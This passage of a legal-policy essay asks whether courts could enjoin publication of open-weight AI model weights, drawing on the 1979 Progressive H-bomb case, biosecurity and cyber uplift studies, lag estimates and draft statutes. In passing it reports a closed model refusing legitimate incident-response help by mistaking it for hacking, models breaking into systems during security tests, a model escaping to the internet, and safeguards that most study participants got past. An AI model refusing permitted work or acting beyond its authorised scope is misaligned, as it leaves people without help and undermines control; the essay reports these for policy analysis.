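Warren's opinion mentions "thermonuclear annihilation", but his finding 21 describes the damage more narrowly, as "accelerating the capacity" of other nations to make hydrogen bombs. He therefore counted a faster weapons program as an injury even if nobody ever used the bomb. By the same reasoning, the government could argue that publishing weights does damage as soon as it makes mass killing easier for somebody.

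Of the ways people might misuse a model, releasing a contagious pathogen comes closest to nuclear war in possible deaths. A cyberattack could kill people by shutting down a hospital or a power grid, but in most the victims lose time and money. The government could probably show harm as severe as Warren found for a model that gave real help with pandemic pathogens, but it would have more trouble doing so for a model that was only good at hacking.

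Causation is less direct than in a troopship case, because the harm depends on what a later user decides to do. That was also true of Morland's article, since a foreign government had to choose to build a bomb, and Warren did not think this broke the chain of causation. But only a few governments could have used the article, and a government that uses a hydrogen bomb has to fear retaliation. Thousands of strangers can run a published model, and some may not expect to be caught. So someone is more likely to choose to do harm with weights than with the article, though that person will usually have far fewer resources than a state.

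Weights also give more help than Morland's article to someone who has made that choice, because a model is a working tool and the article was not. Running a model can take substantial hardware. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501.3 billion weights, which take up about a terabyte at two bytes each. That is too much for a home computer, but a person can rent a suitable server by the hour.

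Warren called the damage "immediate," though it would have taken years to appear. A hacker can use a new model within days, so a finding of immediate harm would be more accurate for cyberattacks than it was for the hydrogen bomb. Biological misuse is slower because it requires laboratory work.

### What the biology experiments measured

The largest experiments on biological misuse used closed models, so they are only indirect evidence about published weights. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked on difficult written questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts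 on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

All the models that Zhang and colleagues name are closed, yet 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. If safeguards on closed models stop so few people, publishing the weights makes less difference than it otherwise would, at least for information of this kind.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this help carries over to a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

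Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, but that difference was not statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

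These results don't show that AI is useless in the laboratory, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But the large contrast with the computer tasks suggests that advice is easier to supply than skill with equipment. Warren made a similar point when he said that a hydrogen bomb takes much more than an article.

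The trial may also be a fair guide to later open-weight models. Hong and colleagues used closed models from mid-2025 with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) turned off, and someone who downloads weights doesn't have to run such filters either. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to eight months overall, so they had probably reached a general level similar to that of the trial's models by early 2026. The gap still matters for harder work. In *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests the analysis of recent biomedical studies rather than misuse, open-weight models passed an average of 70 percent of tasks when they had the data, compared with 89 percent for closed models.

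There is less direct evidence about open-weight models, and most of it comes from their developers. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss weights in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, though it might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. This is the right kind of test for published weights, because a malicious user can do the same training. However, a team with more time or better data might get further.

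Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Half used Beam and half used Kimi for five hours to write laboratory plans for recreating a dangerous virus, and an expert scored the plans. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, and most of the difference came from one Kimi user who scored 56.

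Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial is weak support for that conclusion, though it may be true. The trial had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not measure what either model added. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the company was testing its own product. Reflection treats the score of 56 as an outlier that limits what the averages can show, which is statistically sensible. But if one capable person is enough to cause the harm, the best result matters at least as much as the typical one.

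### Cyberattacks with open models

Governments have tested the hacking ability of open-weight models more directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in the summer of 2026 that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the tests included specific hacking tasks and simulated networks, and AISI warned that the shorter gap gives defenders less time to prepare.

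A few months can make a large difference at the current pace. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly evaluated Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. A court that saw only the gap in months might overestimate what the open model could do.

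The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has evidence that criminals use these models, which tests alone cannot show. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post of November 24, 2026, describes attackers using software that lets AI models plan and carry out attacks. Security testers built these tools for defensive work. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency blamed the lower cost of attacks largely on these tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorized access to models over the internet.

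This is the best public evidence that open weights contribute to real harm, but it is limited. Martin doesn't say how many attacks used open models, and the mention of resellers suggests that some attackers could have switched to a closed model. The NCSC also wrote that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Attackers mainly gained speed, persistence and lower costs.

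The evidence is also very recent. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that as late as November 3, officials were warning of a surge, but experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of newly discovered flaws. The harm could become much more serious. On December 1, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, which had no planted flaw. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the most capable models, an open-weight model could solve the test by mid-2027.

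For now, a court could find with near certainty that somebody will quickly use a capable open model in a cyberattack, but not that the attack will be comparable to a nuclear war. A biological attack could be that severe, but nobody has shown that publishing a particular model would surely lead to one.

### What one more model adds

In finding 15, Warren wrote that the article was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in the public literature. The equivalent question about a model is what it adds to what people can already get from books, closed models and the open models they have already downloaded.

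Reflection rated Beam's biological, chemical and cyber risks as "Limited", meaning that the model did not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders relative to comparable open-weight models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, all 13 open models tested scored well above the 31 percent that Reflection gives as a comparison point for human experts. Beam scored highest, at 61 percent, but four others scored at least 60 percent, so blocking the publication of Beam alone would have kept very little of this knowledge from anyone.

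Comparing each release with earlier ones has a weakness, because many small increases in danger can add up to a large one. If every new model were 5 percent more helpful to an attacker than the best one already available, no single release would look important, but after 20 releases the help would be about 2.7 times as great. Courts usually judge one publication at a time, so they would have difficulty seeing this. Under Warren's approach, the case for an injunction would be strongest against the first developer to publish a much more dangerous model, and much weaker against a developer who published a similar model a month later. It would also be much weaker if foreign or leaked copies were already available.

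### What nobody can undo

Publishing weights is at least as permanent as publishing an article, but the harm may not be permanent. Warren's finding of irreparable damage assumed that a weapon design would stay useful, and the basic physics of a hydrogen bomb doesn't change. A model can become less useful for hacking as companies fix the flaws it can find, and defenders can use the same model to look for those flaws. But many organizations are slow to install fixes, and the damage from a successful attack may last even after the method stops working.

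Defenders have fewer options against biological threats. A government can't get a remedy for a virus to everyone overnight, and deaths can't be reversed. The government would therefore have a much better argument for irreparable harm if it could show that a model gives substantial help with pathogens. A court should still require evidence of that help, because the fact that death is permanent doesn't show that a model will cause deaths.

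### The disparity of risk in numbers

Warren's disparity of risk argument, which left out probabilities, becomes clearer as a comparison of expected losses. On this version, a judge should forbid publication if

p × L > C

Here *p* is how much publication raises the probability of a disaster, *L* is the loss if it happens, and *C* is the cost of forbidding publication. The break-even value of *p* is *C* divided by *L*. The numbers in the following table are invented, with the cost of withholding a model set at $1 billion and each death crudely counted as a $10 million loss.

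| Possible disaster | Loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| A costly cyberattack with no deaths | $2 billion | 1 in 2 |
| An epidemic that kills 100,000 people | $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
| A pandemic that kills 10 million people | $100 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| The death of all 8 billion people | $80,000 trillion | 1 in 80 million |

Under Warren's argument, almost any probability above zero justifies the restraint if the loss is large enough. That conflicts with Justice Stewart's test, which requires that publication "surely" do the damage. Suppose releasing a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of the pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is $100 billion, a hundred times the cost of withholding the model. Warren's argument would justify stopping the release, but Stewart's test would allow it because the damage is far from certain.

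Many people would reasonably side with Warren in that example, but the formula gives the same answer when the probability is a guess. For the pandemic in the table, the answer depends on whether the chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million, and nobody can tell which it is by reading affidavits.

The formula would also permit a great deal of censorship. If 1,000 publications each carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the same pandemic, forbidding all of them would just break even on the numbers above. There would be about a 99 percent chance that the government had blocked 1,000 publications without preventing a pandemic. A person can accept that result as insurance, but it is hard to reconcile with a heavy presumption against prior restraint.

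American courts have used similar reasoning before. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders under a test that weighed the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability". By 1969 the Court had adopted a much stricter rule, under which advocating crime could be punished only if the speech was likely to produce imminent lawless action. Weapon information isn't advocacy, so that rule doesn't settle the matter, but the history is a reason to be cautious about this kind of reasoning.

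Judges may also underestimate how much an injunction harms the people it restrains. In his opinion of March 26, 1979, Warren wrote that an injunction would curtail the defendants' rights "in a drastic and substantial fashion". Two days later, in finding 20, he wrote that on balance it would not substantially harm them. If a judge can discount that harm so easily, weighing it against the harm of publication isn't much of a check on the government.

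A ban on publishing weights would burden many people besides the publisher. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found that open-weight models accounted for 44.0 percent of the 2026 papers that used a single family of models. That figure overstates the burden of an American ban, because much of the recent growth came from Chinese models and a narrow ban would leave most models available. Among papers with no visible link to China, Dunivin estimated that 18.5 percent used open-weight models from countries other than China.

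The calculation can also include very large benefits. If a withheld model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping scientists stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill 10 million people, that chance would offset the danger in the table. The government could answer that scientists can usually do the same work with a closed model. That is a fair answer, but it is another claim about probabilities that a judge would have to evaluate.

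### Acting before the proof is complete

Supporters of restraint can reply that choosing to wait for certainty can be fatal. Mark and Scher point out that governments usually regulate a technology after a catastrophe. For example, the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon. They think regulating after a catastrophe may be too late for an AI system more intelligent than people. The argument also applies to an engineered pandemic, since a court that waited for the first one would act too late to prevent it.

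Read literally, "surely" may require more than any government could prove. Even publishing a troopship's sailing date might not lead to a sinking, because the enemy could miss the message or the ship. But Justice Brennan's wording suggests that only the danger had to be certain, because he required proof that publication would inevitably cause something like endangering a ship already at sea. A government could likewise try to prove that publishing a model would certainly create a grave danger, even if it could not prove that anyone would die.

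This argument is better than Warren's because it makes the government prove something specific about the publication, but it still has two problems. First, Stewart wrote about damage rather than danger. Second, nearly any technical publication creates some danger, so a court would have to decide how much is enough to justify a ban. A small increase in a novice's chance of finishing one laboratory task is a much smaller danger than the one facing a troopship within range of a submarine.

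### The evidence that would satisfy each side

People who oppose a ban on publishing weights could reasonably ask for a controlled trial of the specific model. One group would have the internet and the best open models already available, and another would also have the new model, after testers had removed its safeguards and trained it to be as dangerous as possible. The participants would do harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills, and outsiders would run the trial. If the new model made success several times as likely, including for people with some training, it would be hard to keep calling the danger speculative.

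Such a trial would need roughly 400 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent, the rate in the internet group that Hong and colleagues studied. For hacking, records of real attacks would be more useful. The records would need to identify the model used and show that the attackers could not have done as much damage with an older one.

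People who favor a ban should say what evidence would reassure them. A large trial that found little or no benefit, even with retrained models and skilled users, ought to count heavily. But it could not satisfy someone who relies on expected loss alone. If none of 1,000 participants succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, and lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 participants. For someone who insists on Stewart's "surely," only the disaster itself might be enough proof of the danger. A judge who wanted the evidence to matter would have to choose a required probability between these extremes, and neither Stewart nor Warren gave a number.

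## Whether a ban would keep dangerous weights out of reach

The 1979 injunction lost its purpose when a Madison newspaper printed Charles Hansen's letter, and the government dropped the case. A ban on publishing model weights could also become pointless, and courts would consider that. Judges grant injunctions to prevent harm, and if the harm will happen anyway, the order takes away the publisher's rights without making anyone safer. That was part of the Supreme Court's objection to the West Virginia law in *Smith v. Daily Mail*.

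A ban could fail in four main ways:

- A company in another country publishes a model that is just as dangerous.
- Another developer independently trains a model with the same abilities.
- A thief or an insider releases weights that the developer meant to keep.
- People already have copies by the time a court acts.

### Release abroad

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, but held back the weights until July 27, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each.

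British and American government testers published a joint assessment on July 23, four days before K3's weights came out. NIST reports that K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it initial access. It was well behind the best closed models. On 41 recent flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web code, K3 never managed to run its own commands on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

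The US government therefore had test results before publication, when they would be needed for a ban. But Moonshot is in China, so an American court had no practical way to stop it from publishing.

Judge Warren's order would not have stopped a foreign magazine from publishing the bomb design, just as an American ban would not stop foreign companies from publishing weights. But all five countries with hydrogen bombs kept the design secret, so the most likely foreign sources had their own reasons not to publish it. Leading Chinese AI companies, by contrast, give their models away, which Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) describes as a way to win users from American rivals. That could change. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering its own export restrictions, including on open-weight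 models. Such restrictions could do more than an American ban to keep the weights of powerful models off the internet.

### Independent training, theft and earlier copies

Hansen worked out a bomb design as a hobby, but nobody can work out a model's weights that way. They come from a training run that uses an enormous amount of computing, and few companies can afford to train a frontier model. In this respect, a ban on weights looks more promising than the 1979 injunction.

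A rival doesn't need the original weights if it can train a model with the same abilities, and later developers can often do that with less computing. Epoch AI, a research group, scores models on a common index and estimates the computing used to train them. Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 and took about eleven times as much computing to train, though Epoch labels its GPT-5 entry speculative.

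Closed models can also help rivals catch up through distillation. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable had probably come out too late to matter. A ban on publishing weights would not prevent distillation, which requires only a model's answers.

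Weights are harder to steal than an idea. A scientist could carry the secret of the hydrogen bomb out of a laboratory in his head, whereas a thief has to copy terabytes from guarded computers undetected. But a thief who succeeds has a complete, working model. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. A company that shares its weights with no one is much better protected. A spy agency that stole weights would probably keep them to itself, so a ban might still keep them from ordinary criminals.

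So few copies of Morland's manuscript were already in circulation that the court could make him name the people who had them. Nobody could list everyone who has a copy of weights that were on a public website, even for a day. Downloading K3 would take about half a day at one gigabit per second. An order would therefore have to come before the upload. The Progressive's editors made that easy in 1979 by mailing their article to the government, but a ban on weights would need a rule requiring developers to give notice before uploading.

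### Weights on a foreign server

If the government asked a court to stop an American company from posting another copy of K3, government lawyers could cite Warren's June 1979 ruling. That ruling relied on the rule that a secret stays out of the public domain until the government officially discloses it. Under that rule, Moonshot's release of K3's weights would not have made them public, because Moonshot is not the US government.

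This would be a strange result, and the reasons behind the rule don't fit weights. The rule rests on the assumption that readers distrust unofficial sources, but anyone who downloads a model can run it and see whether it works. Warren thought it was conjecture whether any foreigner had obtained the Los Alamos reports, but there is much less to guess about when a company offers a file to everyone. He also discounted press articles that only mentioned ideas among many others, whereas a full set of weights leaves nothing out. If a judge still wanted official confirmation, the government's own test report on K3 would come close to providing it.

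The government would have a better argument against an American company that wanted to publish a stronger model, because the extra ability would not yet be public.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about four to eight months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives the longest estimate. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 on overall ability and one from February 2026 on hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the most recent figure, from October.

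| Evaluator | Open model | Ability | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

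Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number doesn't show which capabilities open models have matched.

The delay a ban would produce depends on who wants to publish, so it can differ from the lag. If Anthropic decided to publish its best model, a ban might keep equally capable weights from the public for roughly the four to eight months in the table. For a model like Reflection AI's Beam, which open models had already matched, the delay would be close to zero.

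Meta is somewhere in between. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (August 2026), MacCarthy noted that Meta planned to publish the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2 model. The closed version before it had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. On Epoch's index, the original Muse Spark scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K2.6, an open model from the same month. Epoch equates an average gap of 8 points with about four months, so banning publication of a model with a 3.5-point lead might delay access to comparable open weights by about two months. This crude estimate suggests that the delay from an American ban would often be shorter than the headline figures imply.

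### What a delay is worth

Even a short delay could be worthwhile. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

The value of a delay depends on how long defenders need to prepare. Suppose they need *D* months after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, the public is exposed for all *D* months. If a ban keeps the weights unpublished until someone else publishes an equally capable model *g* months later, the exposure falls to *D* − *g* months, or to zero if *g* is at least *D*.

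For hacking, *D* might be eight months, so a six-month delay would cut the exposure to two months. Biological defense is much slower. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that defending against pandemic viruses would take years even in the best case. If *D* is 36 months, the same delay cuts the exposure only to 30 months, a reduction of one-sixth.

That sixth could still be worth more than the delay's whole benefit against hackers, because a pandemic would be so much worse. The earlier invented figures were $100 trillion for a pandemic that kills 10 million people and $1 billion for the cost of withholding a model. If publication added a 1 in 1,000 chance of that pandemic, spread evenly over the 36 months, a six-month delay would be worth about $17 billion. This is the best argument for a ban that everyone expects to fail eventually, and it is a good one if the probability is right,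 but the probability is still a guess.

Extra time to find flaws helps defenders only if companies also deliver the repairs quickly, because a published fix can show an attacker where the flaw is. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* uses the lag to argue against rushing into a ban. If closed models stay about six months ahead, their developers will have six months to warn everyone about dangers and prepare for them, even without a law. Supporters of a ban could answer that this delay exists only because the leading developers choose not to publish their best models, and any of them could change its mind.

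### The dispute of summer 2026

K3 revived an argument inside the Trump administration about restricting Chinese AI. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials had considered several measures in 2025. One would have put Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American dealings with listed companies. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of them. After K3 appeared, David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

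Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by a group of companies on July 24, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse." It still opposes a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. In one example from that month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test. The site's staff asked a closed American model to help analyze the intrusion, but it refused because it mistook the request for hacking. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead, running it on their own computers.

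OpenAI and Google soon signed the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to refuse. In a July 27 Anthropic statement, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. But he doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology.

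Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thought the tests would have to be global to work. He did not explain what should happen to an open model that failed. MacCarthy argues that mandatory reviews are ineffective unless the government bans the models that fail them. Amodei's proposal therefore seems to lead to a ban on publishing some weights, even though he opposes banning open weights as a category.

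Critics pointed out that Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from weaker competition from open models. Nvidia also had a financial interest, since it sells the chips that people use to run open models. Amodei's argument about American businesses is persuasive whatever his motives, and it counts against a restriction that would have helped his company.

According to Lawfare, officials were reportedly weighing measures that included the Entity List and an order on hosting liability. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reported that the administration also considered sanctions and trade bans but backed off for the time being after the industry objected. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that limits on the use of Chinese models were still being negotiated separately from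 the new review framework.

### Hosting companies and business users

Most of these proposals would regulate the companies that host or use a model, since its publisher is out of reach. MacCarthy thinks this could work because, to use a dangerous model, most people would have to download it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which must obey American law. A ban would drive the model underground, as bans do with stolen credit cards, and make it unattractive to ordinary users.

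Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests that the Commerce Department could use its authority over foreign technology in American supply chains to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models. The department used this authority in 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and in January 2025 against Chinese technology in connected cars. The license for Moonshot's K3 model requires any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue that sells access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Officials could also forbid such agreements without restricting the published weights.

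Size also helps keep a model out of criminals' reach. Few criminals own computers that could run a model with 2.8 trillion weights, so many would have to rent computing power. But cloud companies often can't see what customers run on rented servers, and customers can rent servers abroad. MacCarthy accepts that offshore hosting is the real limit and wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on the most dangerous models.

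A cloud provider that runs K3 for customers sells a service, while a website that offers the weights for download publishes them. This difference matters for *Progressive* because an order against the website would raise much the same problem as an order against the developer. An order against the website would also do more than one against the cloud provider to keep the file from people who have their own hardware.

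Criminals who can run dangerous models on their own computers may become common fairly soon. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier models within a year. If that continues, limits on cloud providers would hold back a criminal with a good home computer for about a year after a dangerous ability first appeared.

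## Whether a secrecy statute for weights could survive in court

Even a ban that buys only a few months would need a statute that judges uphold. The obvious model is the Atomic Energy Act, because a court has already enforced it against a publisher. Suppose Congress copied it clause by clause into a Restricted Weights Act:

- Restricted Weights are "all weights concerning" the design, manufacture or use of nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons.
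- The weights are secret from the moment training produces them, whoever trains them.
- Disclosing them to anyone is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or has reason to believe that somebody will use them for that.
- The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is about to violate the Act.
- The maximum penalty is life in prison for the intentional crime, and ten years and a $50,000 fine for the other.
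- Officials review restricted weights continuously and release any that the public can have "without undue risk".

Suppose also that Larch, an imaginary American company, has trained a general-purpose model that is unusually good at biology and plans to post the weights online.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that Congress should build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for them anyway. If courts later decide that weights are not speech, Congress will have limited the government unnecessarily. But without the protections, a court might strike down the law in the middle of an emergency, and the developer could then publish the weights immediately. Vagle's advice seems right, and the redrafts below follow it.

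### What the Act would cover

Larch would call the copied definition vague, because it could not tell from the definition whether it was allowed to share its own model. It would also call the definition overbroad. Any large model trained on textbooks and web pages has learned something about anthrax and computer viruses, so the definition could cover almost every general-purpose model, including ones already widely downloaded. Because the definition picks out weights by subject, a court that considered weights speech would probably apply strict scrutiny.

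The government would answer, citing *Gorin*, that the mental-state requirement limits the Act to people acting in bad faith. It could add that the word "concerning" has worked in the law on nuclear weapons since 1946. But hardly anyone outside the government had data on bomb design, whereas nearly every AI developer would have weights that fit the definition.

Congress could instead define the covered models by the computing power used to train them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July, covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later training by the developer. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A developer can calculate the total before training starts,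 so the rule is not vague, and it does not depend on the information the model contains.

Computing power is a poor measure of danger, though. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computing power, and a small model that specializes in viruses could be more dangerous than a giant one that writes advertisements. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, even though more efficient training is a reason to lower it. If a ban on publishing weights depended on computing power alone, a court would find it badly matched to its purpose.

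A test of what the model can do would match much better. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk points in this direction. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available;
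- by carrying out a cyberattack or something like a murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes information that people can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A fact that people can get only from other AI models might therefore count against Larch, while a fact in a library book would not. This would help prevent danger from growing in small steps, because developers could no longer excuse each new model by pointing to the last one. But it would also let the government block Larch's weights when people already had an equally dangerous model, and a judge might ask what purpose the order served. The bill is not entirely clear on this, because its main definition covers only help "that is not publicly available", and help from a downloaded model arguably is publicly available.

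A capability test has its own weaknesses. Larch can't know whether the government may restrict its weights until the test is done, the result depends on how hard the testers try, and officials could set the passing mark to get the result they want. If the test measures whether a model can explain how to grow a pathogen, it also concerns content. A legally safer redraft would use computing power only to decide who must notify the government and submit to testing, with a lower threshold for specialized biology models, and use the test results to decide whose weights the government may restrict. Officials would publish the test method and passing mark in advance, and compare each model with the internet and the open models already available.

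The statute should also use the words "weights" and "publish". In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political significance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Atomic Energy Act did not mention publishing, which weakened the government's case in 1979 and would weaken it more now.

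### Secrecy before anyone decides

Under a statute copied from the Atomic Energy Act, Larch's weights could become secret as soon as training ended, before anyone had tested them. Its engineers might need security clearances to keep working, and Larch could not send the model to an outside laboratory to test whether it was dangerous without legal risk. Larch would argue that the statute imposes a prior restraint without any official having decided to impose it.

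The government answers that nobody can reverse an upload, so the rule has to apply before publication. That is a good argument for requiring notice and a short wait, but a weak one for automatic secrecy, which does nothing to stop a release unless officials know about it.

The Invention Secrecy Act at least requires an official decision about each invention, though a defense agency only has to give its opinion that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security". The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes a loose process in which the agencies had delegated the decision far down the ranks, the patent office could not challenge it, and the agencies' joint patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders over 40 years.

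Supporters of a weights law could point out that the invention law has lasted 75 years, but courts have barely examined it. Lawsuits since the 1980 report have mostly concerned compensation. In 2014 two inventors, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, challenged secrecy orders on constitutional grounds in a federal court in Michigan, and the case settled. The law is also milder than it looks. The House committee noted that an inventor who doesn't want to risk a secrecy order can publish the idea and give up the patent, a choice Larch would not have under a weights law.

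*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is the best guide to what an advance-approval system needs. Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that the censors would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the system gave exhibitors too little protection. Under the ruling, a censor must either approve a film or go to court to stop it within a short fixed period. The censor must prove that the film is unlawful, and the court must decide promptly. In Maryland the exhibitor had to sue, and one earlier exhibitor needed six months to win, about as long as the injunction against The Progressive lasted.

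In May 1978, ten months before Judge Warren's injunction, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel applied *Freedman* to export rules on cryptography. The rules could require researchers to get a license before publishing technical work in the field. The office told President Carter's science adviser that the rules were unconstitutional where they restrained cryptographic ideas that private scientists had developed, because they covered too much and did not provide for prompt review by a court. It thought a narrower system with proper safeguards might be valid.

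This opinion bound no court, and it concerned ideas that people could read, unlike weights. It is still strong evidence against a weights statute copied from the Atomic Energy Act, because government lawyers wrote it while the National Security Agency was worried about exactly this research. The judges in the later *Bernstein* case reasoned in much the same way, though their court withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion.

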